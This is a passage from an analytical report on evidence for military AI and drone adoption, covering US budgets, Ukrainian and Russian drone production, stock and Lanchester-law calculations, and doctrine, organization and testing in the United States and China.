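Even comparisons within one country can become unreliable when offices are reorganized. In October 2026, before Congress had approved DAWG's funding, the Pentagon began merging the group into a new task force, according to UA.News' *Pentagon incorporates DAWG into new autonomous warfare group*. An analyst who tracked spending by the office's name could mistake the merger for a cancellation.

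### Spending that is costly to reverse

Multi-year production contracts are a better indicator than annual spending totals. They commit a government to buying for several years, often with a penalty for cancelling, so a manufacturer can risk building a new production line. The Senate draft sets aside $40.6 billion for new multi-year contracts for nine munitions, all missiles or guided rockets. By contrast, Defense Secretary Hegseth described his drone request as a one-time investment. If Congress committed to buying drones for five years, that would be much stronger evidence that the United States was changing how it fights.

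Funding for training and upkeep is also revealing because it attracts little publicity. In Defense Daily's *Military Services Lag In Training Drone Operators, Former DIU Official Says*, Trent Emeneker, who oversaw drone projects at the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, says the Army and Marine Corps each train only "dozens" of drone operators a year when they need thousands. The Pentagon could therefore receive hundreds of thousands of drones but have too few trained operators. The $4.3 billion for training, exercises and related costs would help, but it depends on the stalled reconciliation bill.

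Cancelling an older programme to pay for a new one is even stronger evidence, because it angers the officers, companies and legislators who depend on the old one. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the Pentagon requested money for drones and AI while proposing to cut or end funding for the E-7A radar aircraft and the Black Hawk and Chinook helicopters. The Department of War expects to save $2.5 billion by ending poorly performing programmes, such as the Constellation-class frigate, and buying fewer older types. Those savings are less than 5 percent of the cost of Drone Dominance, and the frigate's own problems may explain its cancellation.

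Some of the cuts have not lasted. In *House, mostly, backs $1.5B White House moves to fund E-7 Wedgetail*, Novelly (2026) reported in June that the House had accepted most of a plan to fund the radar aircraft. The Senate draft adds $360 million for Chinook helicopters.

In 2027, the Pentagon may cut other weapons to keep buying drones. Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, has said the department would consider giving up some expensive conventional weapons if Congress rejects the reconciliation money. If Congress agreed to that trade, it would be better evidence of a changing force than the $53.6 billion request, even if the sum were much smaller, because the United States would be risking part of its existing strength on the new systems.

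## Production of drones and munitions

In a long war, a state can keep fighting at full strength only if its factories replace what its forces lose. Crewed aircraft are among the hardest weapons to replace. In *The New Heterogenous Air Force Model*, Layton (2026) argues that factories build modern combat aircraft so slowly that air forces would probably not replace their losses before a great-power war ended. Pilots also take years to train.

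AI would loosen both limits if it could fly the aircraft. A drone that flies itself needs no cockpit or life support, and an air force could store it for years and test it occasionally, like a missile. The size of the force would then depend much more directly on factory output. *The LLM Mirage* adds that losing one costly system to a cheap drone usually matters less than the total losses over time, which the defender may be unable to afford.

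### Capacity, orders and output

Reports of drone production often confuse production capacity, government targets and actual output. The table separates them. First-person-view (FPV) drones are small aircraft that a pilot steers through an onboard camera, usually into the target. Gerans are long-range attack drones that Russia developed from Iran's Shahed.

| Country and class | Capacity | Planned or ordered | Estimated output |
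|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, all drones | 10 million a year | over 7 million in 2026 | 5–6 million in 2026 |
| Ukraine, FPV drones | over 8 million a year | 8–9 million in 2026 | none found |
| Russia, all drones | none found | none found | 1.2–1.8 million a year |
| Russia, long-range drones, probably with decoys | none found | over 100,000 in 2026 | 10,000 a month |
| Russia, Gerans | none found | none found | 5,800 a month |
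| Russia, ballistic missiles | none found | none found | 110 a month |
| China, all drones | none found | none found | 2 million a year, mostly civilian |
| United States, small attack drones | none found | 340,000 over two years | none found |
| United States, newest Patriot interceptors | 2,000 a year by the end of 2030 (goal) | none found | about 600 in 2025 |

President Zelensky gave the figure of 10 million, according to TechRadar's *L'Ukraine veut produire jusqu'à 20 millions de drones*. The figure for FPV drones comes from Ukraine's security council, which counts more than 160 manufacturers in *Ukraine is capable of producing 8 million FPV drones per year* (2026). The defence ministry's plan is smaller, at just over seven million drones of all kinds (RBC-Ukraine, *Мільйони дронів за рік*). In Channel 24's *Украина планирует произвести 7 миллионов дронов в 2026 году* (2026), Andrii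 Tkachuk, a Ukrainian major, said factories could build that many but Ukraine might not have the money to order them.

Independent analysts cited in TechRadar's *Ukraine says allied billions could unleash the largest drone production* estimate that Ukraine built about four million drones in 2025 and will build five or six million in 2026. Its factories would then be running at 50 to 60 percent of the capacity Zelensky has stated. Large capacity figures help Ukraine raise money. TechRadar's *L’Ukraine affiche une ambition gigantesque* reports that a deputy defence minister told NATO legislators Ukraine could build 20 million drones a year if its allies paid enough, and that Kyiv is asking for $60 billion in aid and investment in 2026.

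Deliveries would be better evidence than any of these numbers. Defence Minister Mykhailo Fedorov said that the army received far more drones of many types, including Shahed interceptors, in early 2026 than the year before, but *Pace of drone supplies to Ukraine’s Armed Forces has increased significantly* (2026) gives no totals.

Most public figures for Russia come from Ukrainian officials, who have reasons to stress the threat. In August, Ukraine's military intelligence agency estimated that Russia was making 3,000 jet-powered Gerans a month and 2,800 with propellers. In early 2026, the Ukrainian commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, had put output much higher, at 404 Shahed-type drones a day, or about 12,300 a month (Trud, *Мащабно производство*). He did not say whether this included decoys. In October, the intelligence agency told NV that Russia was producing 10,000 drones a month (*Russia's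 missile stockpile steady at pre-autumn levels despite wave of strikes*, 2026). *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them* (Katola, 2026) reports an order for more than 100,000 this year, an average of at least 8,300 a month.

Decoys could explain much of the disagreement. If 5,800 of 10,000 drones are Gerans, 58 percent are attack drones, which is consistent with Trud's report that attack drones usually make up between half and four-fifths of those launched.

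The growth in jet production also overstates the growth in total output. UNN's *Production of jet-powered "Shaheds" in Russia* (2026) puts total output at 5,500 a month in March, so it grew by only about 5 percent by August. Russia probably made more jets by switching factory space from propeller drones. UNITED24 Media's *How Did Russia Go From Testing Jet Drones to Producing 3,000 a Month?* estimates that Russia took about two and a half years to get from experiments to mass production, so an observer who noticed the early tests would have had plenty of warning.

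The usual estimate of China's drone production, two million a year, mostly covers entry-level models and is almost no help in estimating the PLA's stock. China publishes no comparable figures for military drones. Its civilian factories could probably switch to making simple military drones in a war.

American figures are mostly for orders rather than deliveries. One order under the Pentagon's plan for 340,000 small drones was for 1,320 FPV drones from a Ukrainian company, according to UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026). Asia Times reported that in June 2026 the Air Force awarded production contracts for the collaborative combat aircraft that General Atomics and Anduril are developing. Orders need checking against deliveries because programmes can miss their targets. An earlier programme, Replicator, aimed to field thousands of drones by August 2025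 but had fielded only hundreds by then.

A shortage of interceptors may limit a defender more than a shortage of drones. Russia makes about 110 ballistic missiles a month, or 1,320 a year. Defenders often fire two interceptors at each missile, so stopping them all could take 2,640 interceptors a year. Lockheed Martin built only about 600 of the newest Patriot interceptors in 2025, for the United States and all its allies. In January 2026 it agreed to more than triple that rate by the end of 2030. Ukraine has already had launchers with no missiles to fire, according to Zelensky. To stop Shahed drones, which cost $20,000 to $70,000 each according to Trud, Ukraine increasingly uses small interceptor drones instead of missiles that cost millions.

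### The stock equation

Output alone does not show whether a force is growing, because it must also cover losses:

next month's stock = this month's stock + output − losses

Losses include weapons that the force fires, that the enemy destroys on the ground, and that crash or wear out. Most of the numbers in the following example come from Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's HUR reveals size of Russia's Geran attack drone stockpile* (2026). Russia had about 6,200 Gerans in August, according to Ukrainian intelligence. It launched a record 8,150 long-range drones in May and nearly 5,000 in July. With output at 5,800 Gerans a month, the stock would change as follows.

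| Launches in the month | Share that are Gerans | Gerans used | Stock a month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 100% | 5,000 | 7,000 |
| 8,150 | 100% | 8,150 | 3,850 |
| 8,150 | 60% | 4,890 | 7,110 |

If every drone launched were a Geran, Russia would run out in less than three months at May's pace. If two-fifths were decoys, its stock of Gerans would grow even at that pace. Production would match use if Gerans made up 71 percent of launches. Estimating how long the attacks can last therefore requires knowing how many of the drones are decoys, which Ukraine can learn from the wreckage.

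The equation also helps to show whether a drop in launches means that Russia is short of drones or is saving them. Russia usually launches 150 to 200 drones in an attack while it rebuilds its stocks, and 600 to 1,000 in its largest attacks. Output of 5,800 and launches of 5,000 suggest that it was saving drones in July rather than running short.

In a long war, errors in estimating drone output matter more than errors in estimating the starting stock. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Has 10,000 Attack Drones Stockpiled* reports a stock of about 10,000 propeller drones, but an output of only 2,000 jet drones a month rather than 3,000. Undercounting the stock by 3,800 drones is a one-time error, but overcounting monthly output by 1,000 overstates the total by 12,000 after a year.

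The same equation applies to crewed aircraft, but over longer periods. RUSI's *The Evolution of Russian and Chinese Air Power Threats* reports that the Russian air force received eight new Su-34 strike aircraft in 2022, 11 in 2023 and 12 to 14 in 2024, and forecasts 11 for 2025. That total of 42 to 44 over four years exceeded Russia's losses of the type. Russia's fleet of modern fighters and strike aircraft grew slightly during the war, although a count of losses alone would have suggested that it shrank. But if Russia had lost 40 Su-34s in one week, it would have needed more than three years to replace them.

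### Parts that limit output

Drone factories mostly assemble parts that other companies make, and many of those companies are Chinese. An electric drone's motors need strong permanent magnets, and China makes about 90% of the world's supply. It also makes most lithium battery cells. Skydio, an American drone maker, had to limit customers to one battery per drone in October 2024 after Chinese sanctions cut it off from its supplier. In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for several rare earth metals and for magnets that contain them.

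Russia also depends on China for drone parts. The Geran-3 used a Chinese Telefly jet engine, according to El Español's *Rusia fabrica 3.000 drones Geran-4 y Geran-5 al mes* (2026), and the Geran-4's engine has about twice the thrust. China could therefore influence both Russian and Ukrainian drone production. In a war with China, the United States would depend on its enemy for parts unless it had built up stocks or found other suppliers.

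Suppose the United States builds 20,000 drones a month and has enough imported magnets for six months. If other suppliers can support only a quarter of that output once those run out, it would build 150,000 drones in the first year of the war instead of 240,000, a shortfall that peacetime production figures would not show.

Airframes can also limit drone production. Leaked documents from Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, describe a planned carbon-fibre plant that could supply 28,000 more drone bodies a year and raise output of Shahed-type drones by 78 percent by 2029 (Vivdych (2026), in *Russia's secret drone math*). These figures imply current output of about 36,000 a year, half of what Ukrainian intelligence estimates. The documents may use an older baseline, or Russia may be making fewer of these drones than Ukraine believes.

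Chips are a smaller problem for simple drones, which fly on cheap, widely sold processors. A drone that recognises targets by itself needs a better processor, and the best small computing modules come from a few companies such as Nvidia. An order for a million of these modules would be better evidence of a move to autonomy than an order for a million airframes.

Small drones also compete with artillery for explosives. Eight million FPV drones carrying 1.5 kg of explosives each would need 12,000 tonnes, enough to fill about 1.1 million heavy artillery shells at 11 kg each. The United States stopped making TNT in 1986 and did not order a new plant, in Kentucky, until 2024.

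Missiles and interceptors also need solid rocket motors, which workers must cast, cure and inspect for cracks. In the United States, Northrop Grumman and L3Harris make most of the large ones, and a single company makes the oxidiser for the fuel. Most drones don't need these motors, so an attacker can usually expand drone production faster than a defender can expand interceptor production.

New plants for these parts give earlier warning than finished weapons do. Satellite images show that construction has been under way since May 2026 on about 340 hectares at Alabuga, Russia's main Geran drone factory. The exact purpose of the construction is unknown, but Russia will probably not benefit from it for some time.

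### RAND's four competitions

ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes what Burdette and colleagues concluded in their January 2026 RAND study about each of the four competitions.

- **Hiding against finding:** AI can combine data from satellites, radar and radio intercepts, but it can also direct decoys, produce false radio traffic and time troop movements for gaps in satellite coverage. Combining sensor data is a problem for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, so more computing power would not guarantee an answer in time.
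- **Centralised against decentralised command:** Leaders will probably still set objectives and let local units decide how to reach them, because those units know things that headquarters does not.
- **Cyber offence against defence:** AI could help defenders most by writing software with fewer weaknesses, though an enemy could also attack the AI tools themselves.

The study favours quantity over quality. Its historical example is the German Me 262 jet fighter of 1945, which was about nine times as lethal as the American P-51D. According to the study, three P-51Ds for every Me 262 would have been enough to offset that advantage, and no side is likely to gain a much larger advantage over a sophisticated opponent today.

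ScienceBlog describes a modern version in which 300 superior autonomous fighters meet 950 cheaper drones. The calculation uses Lanchester's square law, which the British engineer Frederick Lanchester developed during the First World War. It assumes that each side's losses per minute are proportional to the number of enemies still shooting. If A superior fighters each kill nine times as fast as one of B drones, then

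dA/dt = −kB and dB/dt = −9kA

where k is the rate at which one drone destroys fighters. It follows that 9A² − B² stays constant throughout the battle. At the start, 9 × 300² = 810,000 and 950² = 902,500, so the drones win. When the last fighter falls, √(902,500 − 810,000) ≈ 304 drones remain.

The drone side loses 646 aircraft and destroys 300 fighters, a ratio of about two to one. ScienceBlog describes the superior fighters as killing nine aircraft for every one they lose, which cannot be true throughout this battle. Each fighter kills nine times as fast as each drone, but this has a much smaller effect on total losses because more than three drones are shooting at each fighter.

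If the superior side did destroy nine drones for each fighter it lost, Lanchester's linear law would apply instead, and strength would grow in proportion to numbers. Its 300 fighters could destroy 2,700 drones, more than the 950 they faced. The superior side would win, losing about 106 fighters and having 194 left.

### Which law applies

The square law fits battles in which every combatant can see and aim at any enemy target. Extra aircraft then help in two ways, by adding firepower and by giving the enemy more targets to destroy. *Drones and the Changing Character of War* states that a force twice as large was twice as powerful before machine guns and modern artillery, but four times as deadly with them.

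The linear law applies when combat breaks up into separate duels, or when both sides fire blindly into an area and a larger force gives the enemy more to hit. Stealthy fighters could create similar conditions in the air if most drones could not find them.

Even under the square law, the larger side gets the full benefit of its numbers only if its drones fight at the same time. If the 950 drones arrive in ten waves of 95, each wave reduces A² by 95² ÷ 9, or about 1,003. After all ten waves, the superior side has √(90,000 − 10,028) ≈ 283 fighters. It has lost 17 aircraft, whereas it would have lost all 300 if the same drones had arrived together.

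Airfields and launch crews matter as much as factories. CSBA's *No Dominant Strategy* models how often American uncrewed combat aircraft could fly during a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in the 2030s, under 15 different basing arrangements. A calculation like this would estimate how many of a country's drones could fight at the same time.

RAND's example is also close to a draw, since the superior side would win if each of its fighters were 10.1 times as lethal as a drone instead of nine times. ScienceBlog is therefore wrong that the cheaper swarm wins every time. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) points out that Lanchester's basic model leaves out reinforcements and that weather, mistakes, equipment failures and luck can change the result of a real battle.

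Whether a state can afford the larger force depends on the price of its aircraft. According to the study, a Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter roughly like the experimental American XQ-58 would. If each superior fighter costs as much as a J-20, the 950 drones cost as much as 202 of them. When both sides spend the same amount, the side with the cheaper aircraft wins under the square law if each costs less than a third as much as a superior fighter, and under the linear law if each costs less than a ninth as much. At a price ratio of 4.7, the drones would win only under the square law.

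Cheap aircraft may become more expensive. CSIS's *Updating Augustine's Law*, which studies the rising price of fighters, presents autonomous aircraft as a more affordable alternative but also warns about their costs. If extra sensors and weapons brought the price ratio below three, the swarm would lose to a force of equal cost even under the square law, unless those additions also made the swarm more lethal.

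Montgomery, Sharp and Hacker (2024) make a different case for superior weapons. They argue that such weapons can weaken an enemy without hitting anything, by forcing it to disperse its forces, operate from farther away or spend more on defence. Lanchester's equations leave out this effect because they count only what each side destroys.

### What a count of drones hides

Scharre observed after a visit that most drones in Ukraine in 2024 were still remotely piloted and depended on a link to their operators (*Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*). The supply of trained pilots can limit a force that relies on such drones as much as factory output can. In *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution*, Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) argue that the Pentagon must also keep changing its culture to benefit from drones.

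A drone can resist jamming without being fully autonomous. A drone that trails a fibre-optic cable is very hard to jam but still needs a pilot. A drone with software that locks onto a target image can finish its attack after the radio link fails, but a person has usually chosen the target. Neither fits RAND's assumption of aircraft that fight without pilots. The production totals for Ukraine and Russia do not show how many drones of each kind they include.

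In a war over Taiwan, most drones would lack the range to reach the island from the Chinese coast, about 160 km away. Ukraine's drones can hit most targets in a zone up to 20 km deep, which the country's defence ministry wants to extend to 100 km. FPV drones would be useful to China mostly after a landing, or if it carried them close to the island. Russia's Geran drones have the range to cross the strait, but Russia makes only about 70,000 a year, roughly one in twenty of its drones. Even the Geran-5, with a range of about 950 km, could not reach the American bases on Guam, almost 3,000 km from mainland China. A War on the Rocks article argued generally that large numbers of short-range systems are not enough if the region requires longer range.

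Ships are also harder to find than trenches, and they move. Naval analysts often use the salvo equations of Wayne Hughes, an American naval officer, in place of Lanchester's laws, because missiles arrive in bursts and defences can stop only so many at once:

ships disabled = (missiles on target − missiles stopped) ÷ hits needed to disable a ship

Suppose each of five ships can stop 12 missiles and survive one hit but not two. A salvo of 60 missiles does no damage. With 70, ten get through, enough to disable all five if the hits are evenly spread. A small increase in the number of missiles one side can launch at once may therefore matter more than a large increase in its annual output.

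Old aircraft can help fill such a salvo. A forum post by Rakesh in *Chinese Armed Forces* relays a March 2026 study by a researcher at Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, which found that China had converted large numbers of obsolete J-6 fighters into attack drones that could exhaust Taiwan's air defences. *10% to 95%*, a post on MiGFlug's company blog, gives unconfirmed counts of more than 500 in total and at least 200 at bases within reach of Taiwan. If Taiwan fired two interceptors at each of those 200, it would use 400, equal to two-thirds of Lockheed Martin's 2025 output of the newest Patriot interceptors. Current production figures would not include these drones, because China built the aircraft decades ago.

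## Changes in doctrine and military organization

New equipment rarely changes the military balance until armed forces reorganize around it. Suppose an artillery unit needs 10 minutes to identify an enemy missile launcher, 20 to get permission from headquarters and 5 to fire. The launcher drives away after 15 minutes, so the unit always misses it. Software that identifies the launcher in 1 minute cuts the total from 35 minutes to 26, which is still too slow. If the army also lets a junior officer give permission within 2 minutes, the total falls to 8. The new rule alone would not have been enough either, because the unit would still need 17 minutes.

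Analysts study a force's doctrine, which is its official guidance on how to fight, and its organization, meaning its units, chains of command and careers, as well as its equipment. An inventory of guns and software would not show a change in the rules for using them.

### The four components of a military revolution

A revolution in military affairs (RMA) is a combination of new ways of fighting and new organization that makes older methods obsolete. Technology often drives it, but Andrew Marshall, who adapted the idea from Soviet writings of the 1980s, held that technology only makes a revolution possible. Daniels (2022), in *The AI “Revolution in Military Affairs”*, looked for four components of an RMA in the American and Chinese armed forces. His analysis, which CSET published, found the following:

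- Technological change: AI was improving quickly in language, vision and decision support, but systems often failed outside the conditions of their training.
- Military systems evolution, or the use of the technology in military equipment: both countries had many AI projects, but the best-known American ones were still immature.
- Operational innovation, or new ways of fighting: both countries' plans still relied on established methods, with AI as an aid.
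- Organizational adaptation, or changes to the structure of the force: neither country had altered its military organizations because of AI.

The last two components can matter most when rivals have similar technology. In the Second World War the American and Japanese navies both had advanced aircraft carriers, and CSET attributes the American advantage to better ways of organizing and using them. That explanation is too simple, because Japan massed six carriers for the attack on Pearl Harbor, which the US Navy had never done, and American shipyards later built far more carriers than Japan's.

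Daniels concluded that AI was unlikely to transform warfare in the near term. His longer paper, *The “AI RMA”*, finds that AI may be more likely to complete the reconnaissance-strike revolution, in which sensors find distant targets and precision weapons hit them.

The American war against Iran in 2026 is the main evidence against the sceptical view. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that the war put AI "at the heart of American warfighting". US Central Command used Claude, through Palantir's Maven targeting software, to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The command operated more than twice as fast as American forces had at the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Annett and Giordano, in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, argue that the Pentagon's adoption of commercial language models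 is also changing who has authority to make decisions. This authority could shift without any change to the organization chart.

The war makes the 2022 findings on military systems look out of date, but it fits the forecast in Daniels's longer paper quite well, since reconnaissance-strike was always meant to let militaries find and strike more targets in a day. The finding on organization is also dated, because both countries have since founded or announced new commands, though it is debatable how much these have to do with AI.

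### Intelligentization on paper and in practice

In 2017, Xi Jinping called on the PLA to speed up intelligentization, its term for building AI into weapons, command and support. In 2020, he listed it as the third step of modernization, after mechanization (acquiring enough modern weapons) and informatization (connecting them through information technology). The PLA aims to be an intelligentized force by 2035, according to *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars* (Tirk, 2026). But *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), a CSET report, found that the PLA had released no official guidance on how it would fight an intelligentized war. The report describes the definitions of intelligentization as purposefully vague, which lets almost any computer upgrade count as progress.

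*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study (Wang, Lathrop et al., 2026), reviewed more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 in 16 journals with links to the PLA. Many of the articles concern the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to destroying it. Two writers from an air defence brigade proposed a system that would work rather like a taxi app. It would issue a live list of targets, and software would assign each one to a suitable weapon, so commanders would no longer assign weapons to targets in advance.

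The PLA seems to have made the most progress in using AI to manage warehouses. Army, navy and air force units in the provinces have reported using it to manage their stores. On faster decision-making and cooperating drones, Wang and colleagues found only conceptual discussion in PLA publications, though they mention a January 2026 state television report that researchers at a military university were testing software that lets one operator control more than 200 drones. A research trial falls far short of a regiment training with such a swarm every week. The PLA also has good reason to publicize its use of AI in warehouses and keep quiet about its use in weapons, so the lack of published applications is only weak evidence that none exist.

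Chinese experts see many obstacles to military AI. Bresnick read 130 articles from 2020 to 2022 and focused on the 59 that discussed them. Twenty of the 59 came from authors affiliated with the PLA and 16 from the defence industry. The experts worried about securing networks, keeping communications working in an intense war and making AI trustworthy. They also pointed to poor military data, a need for better sensors, and weak standards and testing. Many thought the PLA was behind the American armed forces.

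The more recent articles in the RAND study describe similar problems. Data are scarce, especially for underwater operations and complex air combat, and many commanders know too little about AI to question its advice. The PLA already complains of "five incapables" among its officers, including being unable to judge a situation or make their own decisions. Wang and colleagues think the PLA may use more advanced AI to make up for these failings.

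The similarity suggests that the obstacles are hard to overcome, but researchers tend to dwell on unsolved problems because these justify their next project. More than half of the 130 articles Bresnick reviewed did not discuss obstacles. He also treated recommendations as evidence of weakness, because open criticism of the PLA can damage an author's career. This is sensible, but it could lead him to read a routine call for better sensors as an admission of failure.

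### The Information Support Force and the purges

In April 2024 the PLA dissolved its Strategic Support Force, which had overseen space, cyber and electronic warfare since 2015. It divided the work among an Aerospace Force, a Cyberspace Force and an Information Support Force (ISF), which is responsible for the PLA's information networks. In June 2025 the ISF gained its own university, with courses in subjects such as big data and computer vision. The university had been a college of the National University of Defense Technology until the PLA renamed it and raised its rank.

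AI that combines data from several services needs good networks, but the PLA would want those for informatization anyway. Some of the ISF probably consists of existing units under new names. Tirk reports that part of an ISF communications regiment joined an exercise in Tanzania in July and August 2024, about three months after the force's founding ceremony. A regiment can hardly form, train and deploy to Africa in that time, so it almost certainly existed before.

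Purges have removed some of the generals who would direct further reforms. In January 2026 Xi removed Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, and Liu Zhenli, the head of its Joint Staff Department. Tirk expects their removal to hamper strategic leadership and large joint operations but to have little effect on ordinary units. In December 2025 the Pentagon judged that purges were reducing readiness in the short term but might eventually produce a more capable force (Erickson, 2026, *Latest Pentagon Report*). This judgement predates Zhang and Liu's removal, so it may understate the disruption.

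The purges could slow the use of AI in command or speed it up. The official charges against the two generals included undermining Xi's control of the armed forces, and a leader with that worry is unlikely to give junior officers more freedom to act. However, *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Nouwens, 2025) suggests that the leadership could use AI-enabled command to bypass disloyal officers. The paper describes such command as a distant prospect because the PLA lacks trustworthy data and skilled people.

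### The American AI Acceleration Strategy

The United States has set itself public deadlines for adopting military AI. The AI Acceleration Strategy, a memorandum the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, orders the armed forces to become "AI-first". It starts seven projects, including Swarm Forge, in which elite units and technology companies try out new ways of fighting, and Agent Network, which develops AI agents for planning and battle management. Users had six months to give initial demonstrations.

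The strategy also required every service chief and combatant commander to name an AI integration lead within 30 days, who would develop tactics alongside the technology. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI may lose funding. The strategy also calls for the armed forces to receive new commercial models within 30 days of public release. If the Pentagon met that deadline on its classified networks, it would preserve most of the American lead in models.

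Implementation is uneven. Kane and Chaudhry write that the department missed its July deadline for demonstrations and had said nothing about the projects' status by mid-August. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that in June the department announced a plan to field a network of AI agents for battle management and targeting.

Chatbot adoption is further along. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official* reports that in September the Pentagon's AI chief said up to 2 million people a week were using the GenAI.mil portal, compared with perhaps 80,000 users of AI before its launch. Two million is about two-thirds of the department's three million personnel, though such counts are a poor guide to use in combat.

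CSET's analysis lists dependable testing as a sign of deeper change, because a force that relies on AI has to know when the AI fails. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the Pentagon office overseeing the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. Testing may be a weakness on both sides, since Chinese experts complain about it too.

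### New drone commands and rules on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon has repeatedly reorganized its drone programmes. In July 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the creation of a single manager for uncrewed systems (Williams 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters.

*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a 30 November memo that sets out the command's timetable. The project team was to instruct the services on careers in robotics by 4 December. The Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command should reach initial capability by 1 October. Creating such a command requires legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate his existing powers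 if Congress does not act. For now, the command is mostly a planning team, and Congress has not approved most of the money for the drones it would manage.

American policy does not ban autonomous weapons, but it requires reviews to ensure that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In April 2026 the Pentagon quietly revised its targeting doctrine, adding a chapter on the future. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the chapter foresees AI initiating actions while people monitor it, and says the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems". Elsewhere the document warns against over-reliance on AI, and the Pentagon insists that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

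The policy on autonomous weapons matters more than a chapter on the future, which may not change what anyone is allowed to do today. In June, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update that policy, but the change could be partly one of wording. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, describes disagreement over what "autonomous weapons" means. The Pentagon could use a new definition to reclassify a weapon without altering how it works.

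### Ranking the organizational evidence

Organizational changes, like spending, are better evidence when they take substantial resources and are hard to undo. The table lists them from weakest to strongest evidence.

| Evidence | Why it could matter | How it could be mere relabelling |
|---|---|---|
| Speeches | Officers learn what their leaders want | Officers attach the new slogan to existing projects |
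| Doctrine texts | Military schools and staffs work from them | A new chapter describes the future while procedures stay the same |
| New commands | A commander has staff and money and will fight to keep them | Existing units get a new name and do the same work |
| Changed career paths and training hours | People spend years on new work and win promotion through it | Personnel offices recode old jobs, or count chatbot lessons as AI training |
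| Delegated authority to fire | Senior commanders accept the risk of mistakes they did not approve | The new rule describes what air defence crews already do, or applies only in situations that rarely arise |
| Disbanded older units | The force gives up strength it already has | The unit was obsolete anyway, or its people continue the same work elsewhere |

China and the United States have both produced many speeches, texts and new headquarters, but changes to careers are harder to find. The Pentagon planned to label its AI jobs in personnel records by September 2026, but a year before that date the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had received no further information. Labelling would help the Pentagon find its AI staff, but it could also make the AI workforce suddenly appear to grow. The number of drone operators trained is harder to inflate. The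 Army and Marine Corps now each train only dozens a year. For China, Wang and colleagues suggest watching for temporary transfers of PLA personnel to civilian projects that use AI, which one of the Chinese articles proposed.

Delegated authority is the hardest of these changes to observe, because armed forces usually keep their rules for opening fire secret. Outsiders may have to infer it from how quickly units react in exercises.

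Disbanding units is more visible. The US Marine Corps gave up its tank battalions in 2020 and 2021 to help pay for missiles and drones suited to fighting among Pacific islands. Retired generals campaigned against the wider reform, which suggests that it was substantive. But AI had little to do with the decision, so an analyst also has to ask why a force is reorganizing. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* reports that American strategy documents describe AI as supporting personnel rather than replacing them. If the Pentagon disbanded crewed fighter squadrons and retrained their pilots to command autonomous aircraft, it would go well beyond that policy.

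## Tests, exercises and use in war

An army can reorganize around a weapon that then fails in battle, so analysts also want evidence of how well AI-enabled systems perform. The table sorts that evidence into five grades, from weakest to strongest.

| Grade | Who controls the conditions | What success shows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged display | The state that wants to impress | The object, or a model of it, exists | Whether it works |
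| Developer's test | The manufacturer or programme office | It can work in conditions that suit it | How often it fails, and how it copes with an enemy |
| Test against a resisting opponent | Partly a team trying to make it fail | It works despite some countermeasures | Whether ordinary troops can use it |
| Exercise by ordinary units | Commanders and umpires | Ordinary troops can operate, supply and repair it | How it performs under fire |
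| Sustained use in war | Partly the enemy | It keeps working while the enemy adapts | Whether it would work against a stronger enemy |

To grade a case, an analyst asks who set the conditions, who operated the systems, how many took part, how many failed and whether anyone jammed their signals. The number of failures matters a great deal but is often missing. Suppose a drone swarm obeys its operator in one attempt out of five. If the developer films ten attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent, and a broadcaster can show a successful attempt and leave out the rest. If the developer had to announce ten attempts in advance and publish them all, the chance that all ten succeeded would be about one in ten million.

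Highly graded evidence is reliable, but it may not be relevant. For example, years of use against an enemy with weak air defences may be a poor guide to how a system would perform over Taiwan.

### Chinese displays

On 3 September 2025 the PLA drove uncrewed combat aircraft and large uncrewed submarines through Beijing on trucks, in a parade marking 80 years since the end of the Second World War. Foreign analysts could photograph the aircraft and estimate their size, but the parade gave no evidence of how well they fly or fight. A state can also parade mock-ups to mislead its rivals.

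Chinese state television's January 2026 report on a swarm of more than 200 drones is slightly better evidence because it covered a test. But viewers could not check how many drones failed to follow an order, or whether the swarm would have stayed coordinated under jamming.

Much better evidence may not appear before a war. Breaking Defense's *What China's PLA says it is learning from the Iran war* (2026) points out that the PLA has not fought a major war in nearly five decades. Without one, outsiders can at best hope for evidence from a demanding exercise.

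### American uncrewed aircraft

The US Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft made quick progress in 2026, but mostly in developers' tests. In July Anduril's YFQ-44A fired an air-to-air missile for the first time. *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the missile was inert, the target existed only in software, and a human operator kept the decision to fire. General Atomics' YFQ-42A also fired at a digital target, this time from an internal weapons bay (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*). These tests could show that the missile leaves the aircraft safely and that the data links work, but no enemy aircraft was trying to escape or shoot back.

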